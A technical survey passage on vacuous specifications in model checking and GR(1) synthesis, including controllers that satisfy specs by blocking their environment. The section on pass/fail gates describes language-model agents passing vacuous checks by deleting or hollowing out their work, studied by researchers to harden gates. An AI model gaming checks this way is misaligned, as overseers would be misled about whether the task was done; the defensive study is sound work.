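Checking whether false passes detects only models with no infinite run at all. If the mine may also start with low water, there is an infinite trace on which the water stays low forever, so false fails as it should. But every run on which the water rises still reaches a state with no next state three steps later. The requirement G(highwater → X pump) therefore passes because no infinite trace contains high water. The replacement test would report this pass, since replacing X pump with false gives G ¬highwater, which also passes. A search for reachable states with no next state would find the cause directly. For agents, Fisman and colleagues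 exclude the problem by definition, requiring every state to have at least one next state for each input.

### How often specifications contain dead parts

Fisman and colleagues argue that inherent vacuity is common, but they cite little data. They report an earlier experiment on one real hardware block with 50 formulas, in which 9 formulas out of a set of 17 were redundant, meaning that the others implied them. Redundancy is the simplest form of inherent vacuity. An engineer could not necessarily delete all 9, because when two formulas are equivalent, each is redundant given the other, but one of them has to stay.

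Not every redundancy is a mistake. In the two-mode example, a designer may keep the separate requirements because she plans to refine each later, or because the system may get a third mode. Fisman and colleagues still think she should know that the grant currently recurs regardless of mode. For synthesis, they see no such reason to keep the longer specification, and they expect the simpler one to produce a smaller system in less time.

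Maoz and Shalom (2020), in *Inherent Vacuity for GR(1) Specifications*, studied the question for the GR(1) fragment. Specifications in this fragment are lists of assumptions and guarantees, and Maoz and Shalom look for any that add nothing. They also look for domain values that play no part, such as an unused "stop" value for a motor that can go forward, go backward or stop. They turn each question into an LTL satisfiability problem, as in the table for the mine pump, but in a form adapted to GR(1). Their method also covers specifications with past-time operators, monitors (auxiliary variables that record what has happened so far) and ready-made patterns for common requirements.

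Maoz and Shalom introduce the vacuity core to show engineers which lines of a long specification make another line vacuous. In the first mine example, the assumption G ¬methane alone makes the methane guarantee vacuous, so the engineer can ignore the requirement about high water and the assumption about two steps of pumping. In the second, the problem arises only when two assumptions are combined.

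Maoz and Shalom found that vacuities are common in benchmark specifications from the literature, that their tool detects them efficiently and that the cores localize the causes effectively. Removing vacuous elements could also significantly reduce synthesis time, as Fisman and colleagues expected. Maoz and Shalom measured how often specifications contain such elements, not how often the elements lead to a bad agent. A repeated assumption only wastes computing time, whereas a contradiction between assumptions can remove every guarantee.

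### Properties that language models write for hardware

When a language model writes the properties, a model checker may pass some that nobody has thought about. *LASA* (Ankireddy, Paria and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool in which a language model, mainly GPT-4o, reads a chip's documentation and code and writes security properties for it. The tool discards properties that it judges vacuous, translates the rest into SystemVerilog assertions and runs a commercial model checker on them. If the assertions cover too little of the design, the tool prompts the language model for more. Ankireddy and colleagues compared LASA with eleven earlier tools based on language models, none of which checked for vacuity.

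They report counts for eight hardware blocks from two open-source chip designs. Added up, they look like this.

| Stage | Properties remaining |
|---|---|
| Generated by the language model | 450 |
| Relevant and correct | 377 |
| Non-vacuous | 357 |

The vacuity check removed 20 of the 377 correct properties, about 5%. The language model's errors were a larger problem, since 73 of the 450 properties were irrelevant or wrong. For one encryption block, AES-192, that was 30 out of 73.

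The 5% counts the 20 properties that a language model judged vacuous, so it is not a reliable rate of vacuous properties. LASA's published prompts ask the model to memorize nine theorems about vacuity and then judge each property according to them. Several of the theorems are results about computational complexity. One states that a certain decision problem is co-NP-complete, which no hardware property can satisfy or violate. The replacement test would have given a definite answer for each property, and LASA already runs a model checker at the next stage.

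LASA's example of a vacuous property says that if a counter's value is above 1, it must decrease by one in the next cycle. Ankireddy and colleagues call the property potentially vacuous because the counter might be stuck at 0 or 1. Whether it is stuck depends on the circuit, so the property is not inherently vacuous, and a tool that discarded it without checking the circuit could lose a good requirement. The counts are also for GPT-4o and may not hold for the much stronger models that have since replaced it.

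### Pass/fail gates for software agents

Developers of software agents face a similar problem even without temporal logic. They use a program to check whether an agent, usually a language model with access to files and tools, has completed its task. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Bounded Loops*, call this program a gate, and call a gate vacuous if it passes when the files it should examine are missing or empty. An agent can pass a vacuous gate in one attempt by deleting its work.

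One gate, for a task to repair a ledger, checked that debits equalled credits and that every transaction had a category. An empty ledger passes both checks. The agent's instructions forbade deleting transactions, but the gate did not check for deletions. Another gate was meant to catch invented legal citations. It searched for citations using a list of known law reports, so it missed citations from any other report and passed a document that cited an invented case.

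To measure such failures, Bhardwaj and colleagues deliberately damaged work that a gate had accepted, then ran the gate again. They applied this test to 57 of the 69 tasks in a catalogue and found 47 defects in gates that had passed review and shipped. They describe all 47 as vacuity, but their own breakdown includes other kinds of defects.

| Defect | Count |
|---|---|
| The gate accepted damaged work | 20 |
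| The gate still accepted damaged work after a partial repair | 14 |
| The gate reported that it could not run when it should have rejected the work | 11 |
| The gate rejected good work | 2 |

Only the first two rows are wrong passes, 34 in total. These are counts of defects, so they do not give the share of gates that were vacuous.

After the repairs, the gates accepted none of 209 damaged pieces of work. Bhardwaj and colleagues did not trust this result, because they had used the same kinds of damage to find the defects. They froze the gates and tested them on a new kind of damage, which kept the structure of the work but removed its content, such as a contract with all its headings and no text beneath them. The gates accepted 14 of 60 (23.3%, 95% interval 14.4% to 35.4%). In ten of the 14 cases, a gate checked every item in a collection that had become empty, so the check passed. Seven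 other apparent failures were the testers' mistakes. For instance, one task forbade hard-coded delays in test programs, so the emptied programs did meet the requirement.

The 23.3% is the pass rate for work that was hollowed out on purpose, so it doesn't estimate how often agents submit hollow work. Bhardwaj and colleagues wrote the tasks, gates and kinds of damage themselves, and they name this as the strongest threat to their results.

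Bhardwaj and colleagues take the word "vacuity" from model checking and say so. "Every transaction has a category" is true of an empty ledger for the same reason that G(req → F grant) is true of a server that receives no requests. But a gate examines a finished piece of work, while a temporal formula describes an endless run. A gate is also ordinary program code, with no subformulas that a model checker could replace, so they had to find the failures by trying damaged inputs. This method can reveal a vacuous gate but can't prove that none remain.

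Their definition is also much broader than inherent vacuity. Under it, G(req → F grant) would be vacuous, since one trivial way to satisfy the formula is enough. The formula is not inherently vacuous, because other servers satisfy it by granting requests. Their definition is closer to the variant that reports a formula if some system can satisfy it vacuously.

The remedies differ for the same reason. The repaired ledger gate records which transactions were there at the start and fails if any have disappeared. The gate can require this because the agent controls the ledger. A server can't make its clients send requests, so its guarantee can't require that requests arrive.

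## GR(1) specifications and the synthesis game

Computer scientists treat reactive synthesis as a game. The environment chooses the inputs and tries to make the agent break its specification, while the agent chooses the outputs and tries to satisfy it.

### The game and its cost

In the synthesis game defined in *Synthesis of Reactive(1) Designs* (Bloem, Jobstmann and colleagues, 2011), the environment chooses the initial inputs and the agent responds with initial outputs. At every later step, the environment chooses the next inputs, and the agent sees them before choosing its next outputs. Each side may make only the moves its rules allow, and a side with no legal move loses. The agent wins an infinite play if the trace satisfies the winning condition, an LTL formula.

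A specification is realizable if the agent has a strategy that wins every play. Pnueli (2006), in *Synthesis of Designs*, gives two reasons why a specification may be unrealizable. The formula may contradict itself, as g ∧ ¬g does, or the agent may need to foresee inputs. For example, G(pump ↔ X methane) requires the pump to run exactly when methane will be present at the next step. Two attempts in the 1980s to synthesize programs from temporal logic checked only whether the formula was satisfiable, so they would have accepted this formula.

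Pnueli and Roni Rosner showed in 1989 that synthesis from full LTL takes doubly exponential time in the worst case. Pnueli traces each exponent to one step of the standard method. The algorithm first translates the formula into an automaton that accepts the traces satisfying it. This automaton can be exponentially larger than the formula, and it may guess what comes later in the trace. An agent knows only the inputs so far, so the algorithm must convert the automaton into one that never guesses, which can make it exponentially larger again. At n = 10, 2^(2^n) has 309 digits. According to Bloem, Jobstmann and colleagues, this result gave synthesis a reputation as hopelessly intractable and discouraged many practitioners from trying it.

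### The GR(1) form

*Synthesis of Reactive(1) Designs* (Piterman, Pnueli and Sa'ar, 2005) avoids this computational complexity by restricting formulas to a fragment called GR(1), short for generalized reactivity of rank 1. The 2011 paper of the same name builds on this work. A GR(1) specification has three parts for each side.

| Part | Assumptions about the environment | Guarantees of the agent |
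|---|---|---|
| Initial condition | θₑ: which inputs are possible at step 0 | θₛ: which outputs the agent may choose at step 0 |
| Safety relation | ρₑ: which inputs may follow the current state | ρₛ: which outputs may follow, given the current state and the next inputs |
| Liveness goals | a₁, …, aₘ: conditions that are true infinitely often | g₁, …, gₙ: conditions that the agent makes true infinitely often |

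The initial conditions and safety relations become the rules of the game. The liveness goals form the winning condition:

(GF a₁ ∧ … ∧ GF aₘ) → (GF g₁ ∧ … ∧ GF gₙ)

Each goal is a combination of variables without temporal operators, and the safety relations look only one step ahead.

The 2026 paper by Georgescu and colleagues writes the mine pump specification in this form. Initially the water is low, the air is clear and the pump is off. The safety assumptions are the two from the original specification. The safety guarantees are G(highwater → pump) and G(methane → ¬pump), without the X of the earlier version, because the agent sees the new sensor readings before it sets the pump. Neither the environment nor the agent has liveness goals.

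If the specification has N possible states, the algorithm needs on the order of n·m·N² steps, each of which computes a whole set of states at once. N doubles with every additional true-or-false variable, so the number of steps is exponential in the number of variables. It is only singly exponential, as Ehlers and Khalimov (2024) point out in *Fully Generalized Reactivity(1) Synthesis*, and polynomial when the number of variables is fixed.

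Practitioners also use GR(1) because many requirements fit it, some after rewriting. The server's requirement G(req → F grant) does not have the right form, but it is equivalent to

GF ¬(¬grant S (¬grant ∧ req))

The formula φ S ψ, read "φ since ψ", is true if ψ was true at some step so far and φ has been true at every step after it. The rewritten formula is true if, infinitely often, no request is waiting. An extra variable can record whether a request is waiting, which turns the requirement into an ordinary liveness goal. According to Maoz and Ringert, GR(1) covers most of the well-known patterns that engineers use in LTL specifications. *Parameterized Infinite-State Reactive Synthesis* (Maderbacher and Bloem, 2025) lists several tools for GR(1) and a series of case studies.

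Some simple requirements fall outside GR(1). Ehlers and Khalimov give the example of a robot that must eventually stay in a stable zone forever, FG inStableZone. A single such requirement makes the GR(1) algorithm inapplicable, so engineers have to switch to a much slower tool for full LTL. Ehlers and Khalimov's method accepts any LTL formula for the liveness part of a specification and keeps the efficiency of GR(1) when only a few requirements fall outside the fragment.

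Bloem, Jobstmann and colleagues tested the GR(1) algorithm on a realistic piece of hardware, the arbiter that decides which of several competing devices, called masters, may use ARM's AMBA bus. Synthesis took a few seconds for two masters, about an hour and a half for ten and 21 hours for twelve. Most of that time went into constructing the strategy, and only a small fraction into deciding whether the specification was realizable. The circuit for ten masters was about a hundred times as large as a handwritten one, whose size hardly depends on the number of masters. The specification was short and readable enough for ARM's helpdesk to find errors in a draft quickly.

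That specification adds a guarantee to ARM's standard: for every master *i*, infinitely often, either *i* is not requesting the bus or *i* has it. Without this guarantee, the arbiter would not have to serve any master. The arbiter can still satisfy the guarantee without ever granting the bus to a master that withdraws its request from time to time.

### Computing the winning states

To decide whether a specification is realizable, the algorithm computes the set of states from which the agent can win. It does so with one basic operation. For a set of states S, Pre(S) contains every state from which the agent can force the next state to be in S, whatever legal input the environment chooses. The set of winning states is

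Win = νZ. ⋀ⱼ μY. ⋁ᵢ νX. [ (gⱼ ∧ Pre(Z)) ∨ Pre(Y) ∨ (¬aᵢ ∧ Pre(X)) ]

The symbols ν and μ stand for loops that recompute a set until it stops changing. A ν loop starts with all states and removes some in each round, while a μ loop starts with the empty set and adds states. The formula computes a set for every agent goal gⱼ and keeps the states that belong to all of these sets. To find the set for each gⱼ, it computes a set for every environment goal aᵢ and keeps the states that belong to at least one of them.

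The bracket contains three kinds of state.

| Term | What it means |
|---|---|
| gⱼ ∧ Pre(Z), the goal term | The agent's current goal is true here, and the agent can force the play into another winning state, where it turns to its next goal |
| Pre(Y), the progress term | The agent can force the play closer to such a state |
| ¬aᵢ ∧ Pre(X), the waiting term | The environment's goal aᵢ is not true here, and the agent can wait, possibly forever, until the environment meets it |

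Y has to be a μ loop because progress towards the goal must end. The loop starts at the goal and works outwards, so each state enters Y after a finite number of rounds, and an agent that always moves to states from earlier rounds can't circle forever. X is a ν loop because the agent may wait forever.

### A courier robot and a door

In one example game with five states, a robot carries parcels from a depot to a customer, and the environment controls the depot door. The assumption is that the door is open infinitely often, and the guarantee is that the robot makes a delivery infinitely often. Once open, the door stays open until the next delivery.

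| State | Door open | Delivery | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut: the robot is in the depot | no | no | Shut or Open, as the environment chooses |
| Open: the robot is in the depot | yes | no | Hall or Stairs, as the robot chooses |
| Hall: the robot is on its way | yes | no | Customer |
| Customer: the robot hands over a parcel | yes | yes | Shut or Open, as the environment chooses |
| Stairs: the robot is stuck on the stairs | yes | no | Stairs |

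Each side has one goal, so the algorithm only has to run the three loops. Z starts with all five states, and Y grows as follows.

| Round of Y | Goal term | Progress term | Waiting term | Y after the round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Customer | none | none | Customer |
| 2 | Customer | Hall | none | Customer, Hall |
| 3 | Customer | Hall, Open | Shut | Customer, Hall, Open, Shut |

A fourth round adds nothing. Shut is the only state in which the door is closed, so it is the only candidate for the waiting term. In rounds 1 and 2, the algorithm tries Shut and then removes it, because the environment could open the door and take the play to Open, which the algorithm has not yet found to be safe. In round 3, Open joins through the progress term, so both possible successors of Shut are in X and Shut stays.

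The outer loop repeats the computation with Z reduced to these four states. Customer still qualifies, since it leads only to Shut or Open, and nothing else changes. The robot therefore wins from every state except Stairs. Its strategy follows from the order in which the states entered Y. From Open it drives into the hall, because Hall entered Y before Open did and Stairs never entered.

Without the waiting term, Shut would be a losing state, since the environment can keep the door closed forever. Customer would then drop out in the next round of Z because it can lead to Shut, leaving no winning states.

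The same term lets the robot win without delivering anything. If the door never opens, the play stays in Shut forever, so the assumption is false and the specification counts as satisfied. This holds whether somebody else keeps the door closed or the robot has bolted it.

With several goals, the agent also needs to remember which one it is pursuing. Maderbacher and Bloem describe a robot on a track that must visit a loading zone at one end and an unloading zone at the other, each infinitely often, while wind can push it one step either way. They assume that the wind blows in each direction infinitely often. The program that satisfies this specification stores the robot's current target zone in a variable and switches it on arrival. If the wind blows against the robot at every step, each move only cancels the wind, and the robot stands still forever. The program still satisfies the specification,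 because the wind never blows the other way, which violates the assumption.

The algorithm needs computation proportional to N², although its three nested loops would suggest N³. *Performance Heuristics for GR(1) Synthesis and Related Algorithms* (2017) notes that a set that only grows or only shrinks can change at most N times. Maderbacher and Bloem explain that N² is enough because the new sets X can only be smaller than the old ones when Z shrinks, so the algorithm can start each X loop from its previous result instead of from all states.

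### Plain and strict implication

Because the safety relations are rules of the game, an agent that breaks one of them loses, unless the environment has broken a rule first. The GR(1) game therefore doesn't implement the plain implication "assumptions → guarantees". It implements three requirements, which together make up strict implication:

θₑ → θₛ

θₑ → G(H ρₑ → ρₛ)

(θₑ ∧ G ρₑ) → ((GF a₁ ∧ … ∧ GF aₘ) → (GF g₁ ∧ … ∧ GF gₙ))

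H means "at every step so far". The middle line requires the agent to keep its safety relation for as long as the environment has kept its own. The environment's liveness goals appear only in the last line, so if the environment misses them, the agent is released only from its own liveness goals.

Every agent that satisfies the strict version also satisfies the plain one, but some agents satisfy only the plain one. Bloem, Jobstmann and colleagues show the difference with an example they credit to Oded Maler. The environment has a counter that can go up to 10, and the agent has one that can go up to 5. Each must increase its counter at every step, which neither can do forever. Under the plain reading, the assumption is false on every trace, so the specification is realizable and every agent satisfies it. Under the strict reading, it is unrealizable because the agent gets stuck at 5 while the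 environment can still count. If the two limits are swapped, the environment fails first, and the specification is realizable under both readings.

They prefer the strict reading for this reason. If an agent can win only by breaking its own safety guarantees, the designer should learn this from an "unrealizable" verdict. Their choice does not depend on which algorithm is available, because they show that a GR(1) game can also decide the plain implication, with two added variables that record whether each side has kept its initial and safety conditions so far.

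Under the strict reading, the mine pump's two safety guarantees still apply even with the contradictory assumption GF(highwater ∧ methane) from the previous section. They depend only on the safety assumptions, which an environment can satisfy forever.

A liveness guarantee has no such protection. Suppose the designer also requires GF pump, so that the pump does not seize up in a dry season, and assumes GF ¬methane, so that there are always safe occasions to run it. If the assumptions are consistent, the algorithm has to find a strategy that runs the pump infinitely often. But the contradictory assumption gives the environment a goal, highwater ∧ methane, that is false in every state the environment can legally enter. The waiting term therefore adds all these states in the first round of Y, and a strategy that keeps the pump off throughout an endless dry season wins.

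The designer could protect the test run by giving it a deadline, such as once every thousand steps, which would make it a safety guarantee. She would then have to assume that no leak lasts that long, much as *DCSYNTH* limits the length of leaks. Even strict implication doesn't prevent a vacuous win if the safety assumptions contradict each other. If the water must always be high and methane always present, but never both at once, the environment has no legal first move and the agent wins without acting.

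### Four goals for a synthesized agent

Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues, in their 2014 paper on assumptions, list four goals for a desirable agent.

- **Be correct.** Fulfil the guarantees if the environment fulfils the assumptions.
- **Don't be lazy.** Fulfil the guarantees as well as possible in as many situations as possible, even when the assumptions fail.
- **Never give up.** If no strategy can ensure the guarantees against every environment, satisfy them whenever the environment's actual behaviour allows it.
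- **Cooperate.** Where possible, allow or help the environment to fulfil the assumptions.

They argue that standard synthesis from the plain implication guarantees only correctness. Their example is a flight control system that has to work as long as fewer than 100 planes arrive at once. When the 101st plane arrives, a lazy system may stop serving all of them, because the implication is already satisfied. It would be better to ignore the extra plane or respond slightly more slowly.

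The GR(1) algorithm can also produce this laziness once a safety assumption fails. To turn a strategy into a circuit, Bloem, Jobstmann and colleagues compute the situations in which each output must be 1 and those in which it must be 0. Situations that can arise only after a broken assumption are in neither group, so the method chooses whichever value makes the circuit simpler. Bloem and colleagues call this arbitrary behaviour a disadvantage of their algorithm.

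Never giving up concerns situations where the agent would lose against the worst possible environment. For example, a flight control system might handle many more than 100 planes if they don't all signal an emergency at once. Standard synthesis considers only the worst case, so it reports that the specification is unrealizable and returns no agent. Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues give the formula GF(o ∧ X i), where the agent sets o and the environment sets i. No agent can ensure that the formula holds, but one that sets o to true as often as possible has a much better chance of satisfying it than one that never does.

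Cooperation matters when the environment is another component the same engineers are building, because a component that makes its neighbour fail breaks the whole system. Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues express a preference for cooperation by changing the scores in their payoff matrix for the plain implication, where only the order of the scores within each column matters.

| Assumptions | Guarantees | Plain implication | Not lazy | Cooperative |
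|---|---|---|---|---|
| kept | kept | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| kept | broken | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| broken | kept | 1 | 2 | 0.75 |
| broken | broken | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Only the cooperative scoring treats a failure on both sides as the worst outcome.

Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues regard strict implication as a partial remedy for laziness, because the agent has to keep its safety guarantees even when the environment misses its liveness goals. But the algorithm still treats the environment as an opponent, and the agent may still miss its own liveness goals if the environment misses one. *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (2019) also requires the agent to always leave the environment able to reach its goals, and computing such an agent takes a fourth nested loop.

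## Controllers that succeed by making their assumptions fail

An agent can satisfy "assumptions → guarantees" by using its own outputs to make the assumptions false, like the coach who injures his own player. Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues give a small formula for which this works. The environment sends requests r, and the agent sends grants g:

(GF r ∧ G(r → X(¬r W g))) → G(r → X g)

The formula assumes that requests arrive infinitely often and that, after each request, the environment sends no further request until it gets a grant. Its guarantee is that a grant follows every request at the next step.

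An agent that never grants satisfies this formula because the left side is then false on every trace. If the environment never sends a request, GF r is false. If it sends one, the rule about repeated requests forbids another until a grant arrives. No grant ever comes, so a second request breaks the rule. Without a second request, requests do not arrive infinitely often, and GF r is again false.

Strict implication, the GR(1) reading, rules this agent out. At step 6 the agent has failed to grant the request from step 5, while the environment has broken no safety assumption. The failure of GF r does not excuse the agent, because GF r is a liveness assumption and the broken guarantee is a safety property.

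The protection disappears if the designer removes the deadline for granting by changing the guarantee to G(r → F g). An agent that never grants then breaks no safety guarantee, because at every finite step the grant could still come. It violates a liveness guarantee, but strict implication doesn't require that guarantee here because the assumption GF r is false. The table shows whether an agent that never grants meets each version.

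| Guarantee | Plain implication | Strict implication |
|---|---|---|
| G(r → X g) | satisfied | violated |
| G(r → F g) | satisfied | satisfied |

An agent that grants at every step meets both guarantees in any environment, so the assumptions are unnecessary for either one. But once the assumptions are in the formula, an agent that never grants satisfies it just as well.

### Robots that stand in the way

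Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck's *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* shows the same failure with two robots in a six-cell maze. The agent controls one robot and the environment controls the other.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper row | the agent's goal | passage | the other robot's goal |
| Lower row | the other robot's goal and starting point | passage | the agent's goal and starting point |

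Walls separate the upper and lower cells in the left and right columns, so a robot can change rows only through the passage in the middle column. Each robot moves at most one cell per step and cannot enter an occupied cell. The agent has to visit both of its goals infinitely often. The other robot could prevent this by parking in the passage, so the designer assumes that the other robot also visits both of its own goals infinitely often, which requires it to keep leaving the passage.

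A sensible agent waits in the lower right cell until the other robot has gone up, moves into the passage, lets the other robot reach the upper right cell, and then goes up and left to its own goal. It returns in the same way. When Majumdar and colleagues ran the GR(1) tool slugs on this specification, it produced an agent that waits for the other robot to go up, then drives to the lower left cell and stays there forever. The other robot can then never return to its goal, so the assumption is false and the agent no longer has to visit anything. If the other robot hesitates at the start, the agent parks in the passage instead.

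In *Synthesizing Cooperative Reactive Mission Plans* (Ehlers, Könighofer and Bloem, 2015), a robot patrols between two cells of a 15-by-8 grid that it shares with a moving obstacle, which may be a human or another robot. The robot's controller is synthesized under the assumption that the obstacle eventually moves away if the two have been next to each other for a long time. When the obstacle stands in a corner, the robot often goes over and traps it there instead of going to its goal. The robot heads for its goal only when it is already very close.

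The GR(1) algorithm produces this preference because it ranks states by how quickly the agent can secure a win, and blocking is often quicker than doing the job. Suppose the courier robot from the previous section can also shut the depot door when it is open and bolt it for good. This adds a sixth state, Bolted, in which the door is closed and which the robot never leaves. The algorithm adds Bolted to its set of winning states in the first round, together with Customer, because the robot can wait there forever for a door that never opens. It adds Hall and Open in the second round. The strategy always moves to a state from an earlier round, so from Open the robot has to choose Bolted over driving to the customer, which would take one more step.

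*Synthesizing a Lego Forklift Controller in GR(1)* (2016) describes a forklift that did much the same. Its designers had assumed that the station sensor's reading does not change while the forklift stands still, and that the forklift eventually leaves a station if it moves forward. One synthesized controller drove forward for a step and, if the sensor still reported the station, stopped forever. Because the reading could not change while the forklift stood still, the forklift never left the station, which made the second assumption false. The designers found this by reading the controller. Towards the end of the project, the controllers were too large to check this way, and the designers wanted an automatic check.

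### Well-separated specifications

Uri Klein and Amir Pnueli had already described such a check in 2010. They called a specification well-separated if the agent cannot force the environment to violate the assumptions made about it. To test for this, an engineer keeps the assumptions but replaces the agent's initial condition and safety relation with "true", so that it may do anything, and its liveness goal with "false", so that it cannot win by doing its job. If the agent still wins this game from a state that can arise, it must do so by making the assumptions fail.

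In the request example, the agent wins the modified game by never granting, so the specification is not well-separated. The existing GR(1) algorithm can solve this game. Setting the goal g to false removes the goal term from the formula for the winning states. The agent then wins from any state where it can reach a state in which it can keep one of the environment's goals false forever, or in which the environment has no legal move.

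Maoz and Ringert (2016), in *On Well-Separation of GR(1) Specifications*, ran such an analysis on 79 specifications and concluded that non-well-separation is a common problem. They also compute a strategy that shows how the agent can force the environment to violate its assumptions, and a core, which is a minimal set of assumptions that together make this possible. Their later Spectra tools highlight the core in the engineer's editor. For the request example, the core contains both assumptions, because an environment can always satisfy either one alone, whatever the agent does.

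Such a count shows how many specifications let an agent succeed by making its assumptions fail, but not how many synthesized agents do so. The check also ignores the agent's own guarantees, so it can flag a specification in which every way of forcing a violation would break one of them. Passing the check does not make an agent useful, either. The pipeline in *Realizability Is Not Enough* (Conner, Luzier and colleagues, 2026) synthesizes robot supervisors, programs that choose a robot's next action when the last one reports success or failure. It uses the well-separation check only for diagnosis, which also reports whether the agent can force the violation from every start or only from some later state. A separate program then examines each finished strategy for deadlocks and for cycles from which the robot can no longer reach its goal, and blocks any strategy that contains either.

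Conner and colleagues compared several ways of specifying what happens when an action fails and the robot tries again, on tasks ranging from a coffee maker to a quadcopter. One formulation puts a fairness condition on the outcomes of retried actions and adds a memory of pending completions. Its specifications were realizable, but their strategies entered cycles from which they could not reach the goal. Only a formulation based on the system's own goals, without that memory, gave executable controllers in all six comparisons.

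An engineer who learns that a specification is not well-separated can try to repair its assumptions. Ehlers and colleagues consider a door that is assumed to open infinitely often, but never while the robot stands close behind it. A robot that stands there forever keeps the door shut and so does not have to do its task. The engineer could rewrite the assumption so that the door may stay closed while the robot is behind it. Ehlers and colleagues object that such cases can be numerous and hard to find, and that listing an exception for each would defeat the purpose of synthesis.

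Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues report a stricter guideline from work by D'Ippolito and others, which is to accept only assumptions that the environment can fulfil whatever the agent does. They consider this condition rather strong. An engineer can test it by running the synthesis algorithm with the two sides' roles swapped. The assumption in the maze example fails the test, and no small change to it would help, because any robot in a narrow passage can block another.

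### Agents that leave the environment a way

If the specification has to stay as it is, the remaining option is to put a stronger requirement on the agent. Majumdar and colleagues require it to be non-conflicting. This means that every finite prefix of a trace the agent can produce must have an infinite continuation, also one the agent can produce, on which the environment meets all its liveness assumptions. The environment does not have to choose that continuation.

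The robot parked in the lower left cell fails this condition because, once it parks, the other robot can never return to that cell. The sensible robot passes because it always moves on after a finite wait if the other robot does its part.

Non-conflictingness is not a property of traces in Manna and Pnueli's sense, where an agent has a property if each of its traces belongs to a given set. Suppose that in one depot the environment can open the door at any step but never happens to do so, while in another the robot bolted the door before the start. Both depots produce the same trace, with no open door and no delivery at any step. The first robot is non-conflicting, so a set of acceptable traces would have to include this one. But this is the only trace the second robot can produce, so the second robot would wrongly count as non-conflicting too. The robots differ in the other traces that the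 first one allows.

Therefore, no LTL formula can express the condition, and no change to the GR(1) specification can add it. A logic with operators for possible futures can express it. For a single assumption GF a, the CTL formula is AG EF a, which means that from every reachable state, some possible future reaches a state where a is true.

#### The fourth loop

The algorithm therefore has to change. Majumdar and colleagues add an innermost loop W to the standard three and replace the waiting term. For one assumption GF a and one guarantee GF g, the winning states are

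νZ. μY. νX. μW. [ (g ∧ Pre(Z)) ∨ Pre(Y) ∨ (¬a ∧ Cond(W, X ∧ ¬a)) ]

A state belongs to Cond(W, V) if some legal move from it, by whichever side moves there, leads into W, and the agent can force the next state to be in W or V. The standard algorithm lets the agent wait wherever it can stay forever without a becoming true. Here, the environment must also be able to end the wait by moving closer to the agent's goal. W is computed by a μ (least-fixed-point) loop, so each waiting state has a finite path out.

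For the courier robot with the bolt, the two algorithms add these states in each round of Y:

| Round of Y | Three loops | Four loops |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Customer, Bolted | Customer |
| 2 | Hall, Open, Shut | Hall |
| 3 | none | Open, Shut |

With four loops, Bolted never enters W, because its only move leads back to itself and never to a state already in W. Shut enters in the third round, because the environment can open the door. Open now enters after Hall, and the robot drives into the hall and delivers its parcel.

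This strategy is sure to be non-conflicting only if every trace that meets the guarantees also meets the assumptions. The courier meets this condition because every delivery requires an open door. In other games, the agent might repeatedly reach its goals while preventing the environment from reaching its own. Majumdar and colleagues check for this and, where necessary, add the neglected assumption to the agent's goals. This does not change what the implication requires, because a → g is equivalent to a → (g ∧ a). With that addition, the algorithm finds a non-conflicting winning strategy whenever one exists.

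#### What it costs

The extra loop does not change the worst-case bound, which is still on the order of n·m·N² steps. The known bound for nested loops of alternating kinds has an exponent of half the number of loops, rounded up, which is 2 for both three and four loops. Among algorithms that process states one at a time instead of in sets, the new method is worse in theory, though Majumdar and colleagues suspect that a better algorithm could close the gap.

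In practice it was slower. They implemented it as an extension of slugs and enlarged the maze either by adding rows with more goals or by adding columns.

| Maze (columns × rows) | Three loops: states in the strategy | Three loops: time | Four loops: states in the strategy | Four loops: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 2 | 10 | under 1 s | 46 | under 1 s |
| 3 × 10 | 34 | under 1 s | 1,401 | 8 s |
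| 3 × 20 | 64 | 21 s | 5,799 | 201 s |
| 25 × 2 | 94 | under 1 s | 2,144 | 4 s |
| 63 × 2 | 397 | under 1 s | 14,259 | 32 s |

Every strategy from the standard algorithm in this table blocks the other robot, so the algorithm's speed and the small size of its strategies don't help the designer. For a fairer comparison, Majumdar and colleagues let the other robot move two cells at a time and jump over the agent, so that no agent could block it. The strategies were then closer in size. For the 3 × 20 maze, the standard algorithm produced a strategy with 3,926 states in 37 seconds, and the new one produced a strategy with 6,000 states in 163 seconds. For the 63 × 2 maze, the standard algorithm took 2 seconds and the new one 54. A shortcut that pairs each guarantee with just one assumption found no strategy in the mazes wider than three columns.

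The measurements come from one family of mazes that the method's inventors designed to provoke the problem. The only other tests were three safety specifications without liveness assumptions, where both algorithms gave the same strategies in almost the same time. How much the fourth loop slows synthesis on a large industrial specification is still unknown. A tenfold slowdown would be tolerable for a run of a few minutes, but not for one like the bus arbiter with twelve masters, which took 21 hours.

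Majumdar and colleagues also point out that their condition assumes a very flexible environment. The agent has to leave some way open, but the real environment may be unable to take it. Suppose the other robot has to return to the lower left cell to recharge its battery before it can go on to the upper right. The agent is waiting in the passage for the other robot to reach the upper right cell, so the other robot can't get back to recharge. It is stuck, even though the condition holds in the model, which leaves out the battery.

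### What other remedies demand of the environment

Non-conflicting agents keep their guarantees if the environment meets its assumptions without help when nothing prevents it. Other approaches differ mainly in how much they rely on the environment to do.

| Approach | The agent's guarantees hold if |
|---|---|
| Obliging games | the environment makes any legal moves at all |
| Non-conflicting agents | the environment meets its assumptions, which the agent always leaves possible |
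| Assume-guarantee synthesis | the other component meets its own specification, in whatever way |
| Assume-admissible synthesis | the environment avoids strategies that are worse than another of its strategies |
| Rational synthesis | the other components follow the strategies that the algorithm proposes to them |

In obliging games, which Chatterjee, Horn and Löding introduced in 2010, the agent must also leave the environment a way to reach its goals. But the agent must keep its guarantees even if the environment doesn't use it, so fewer specifications have a solution. The maze has no solution, because the other robot can stop in the passage.

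In assume-admissible synthesis, the environment may use only strategies that no other strategy dominates. One strategy dominates another if it does at least as well against every opponent and better against at least one. Majumdar and colleagues consider this a stronger assumption than their own. The method must also solve two synthesis problems, one for each side, while theirs solves only one. But it accepts a much wider class of specifications than GR(1), as do obliging games.

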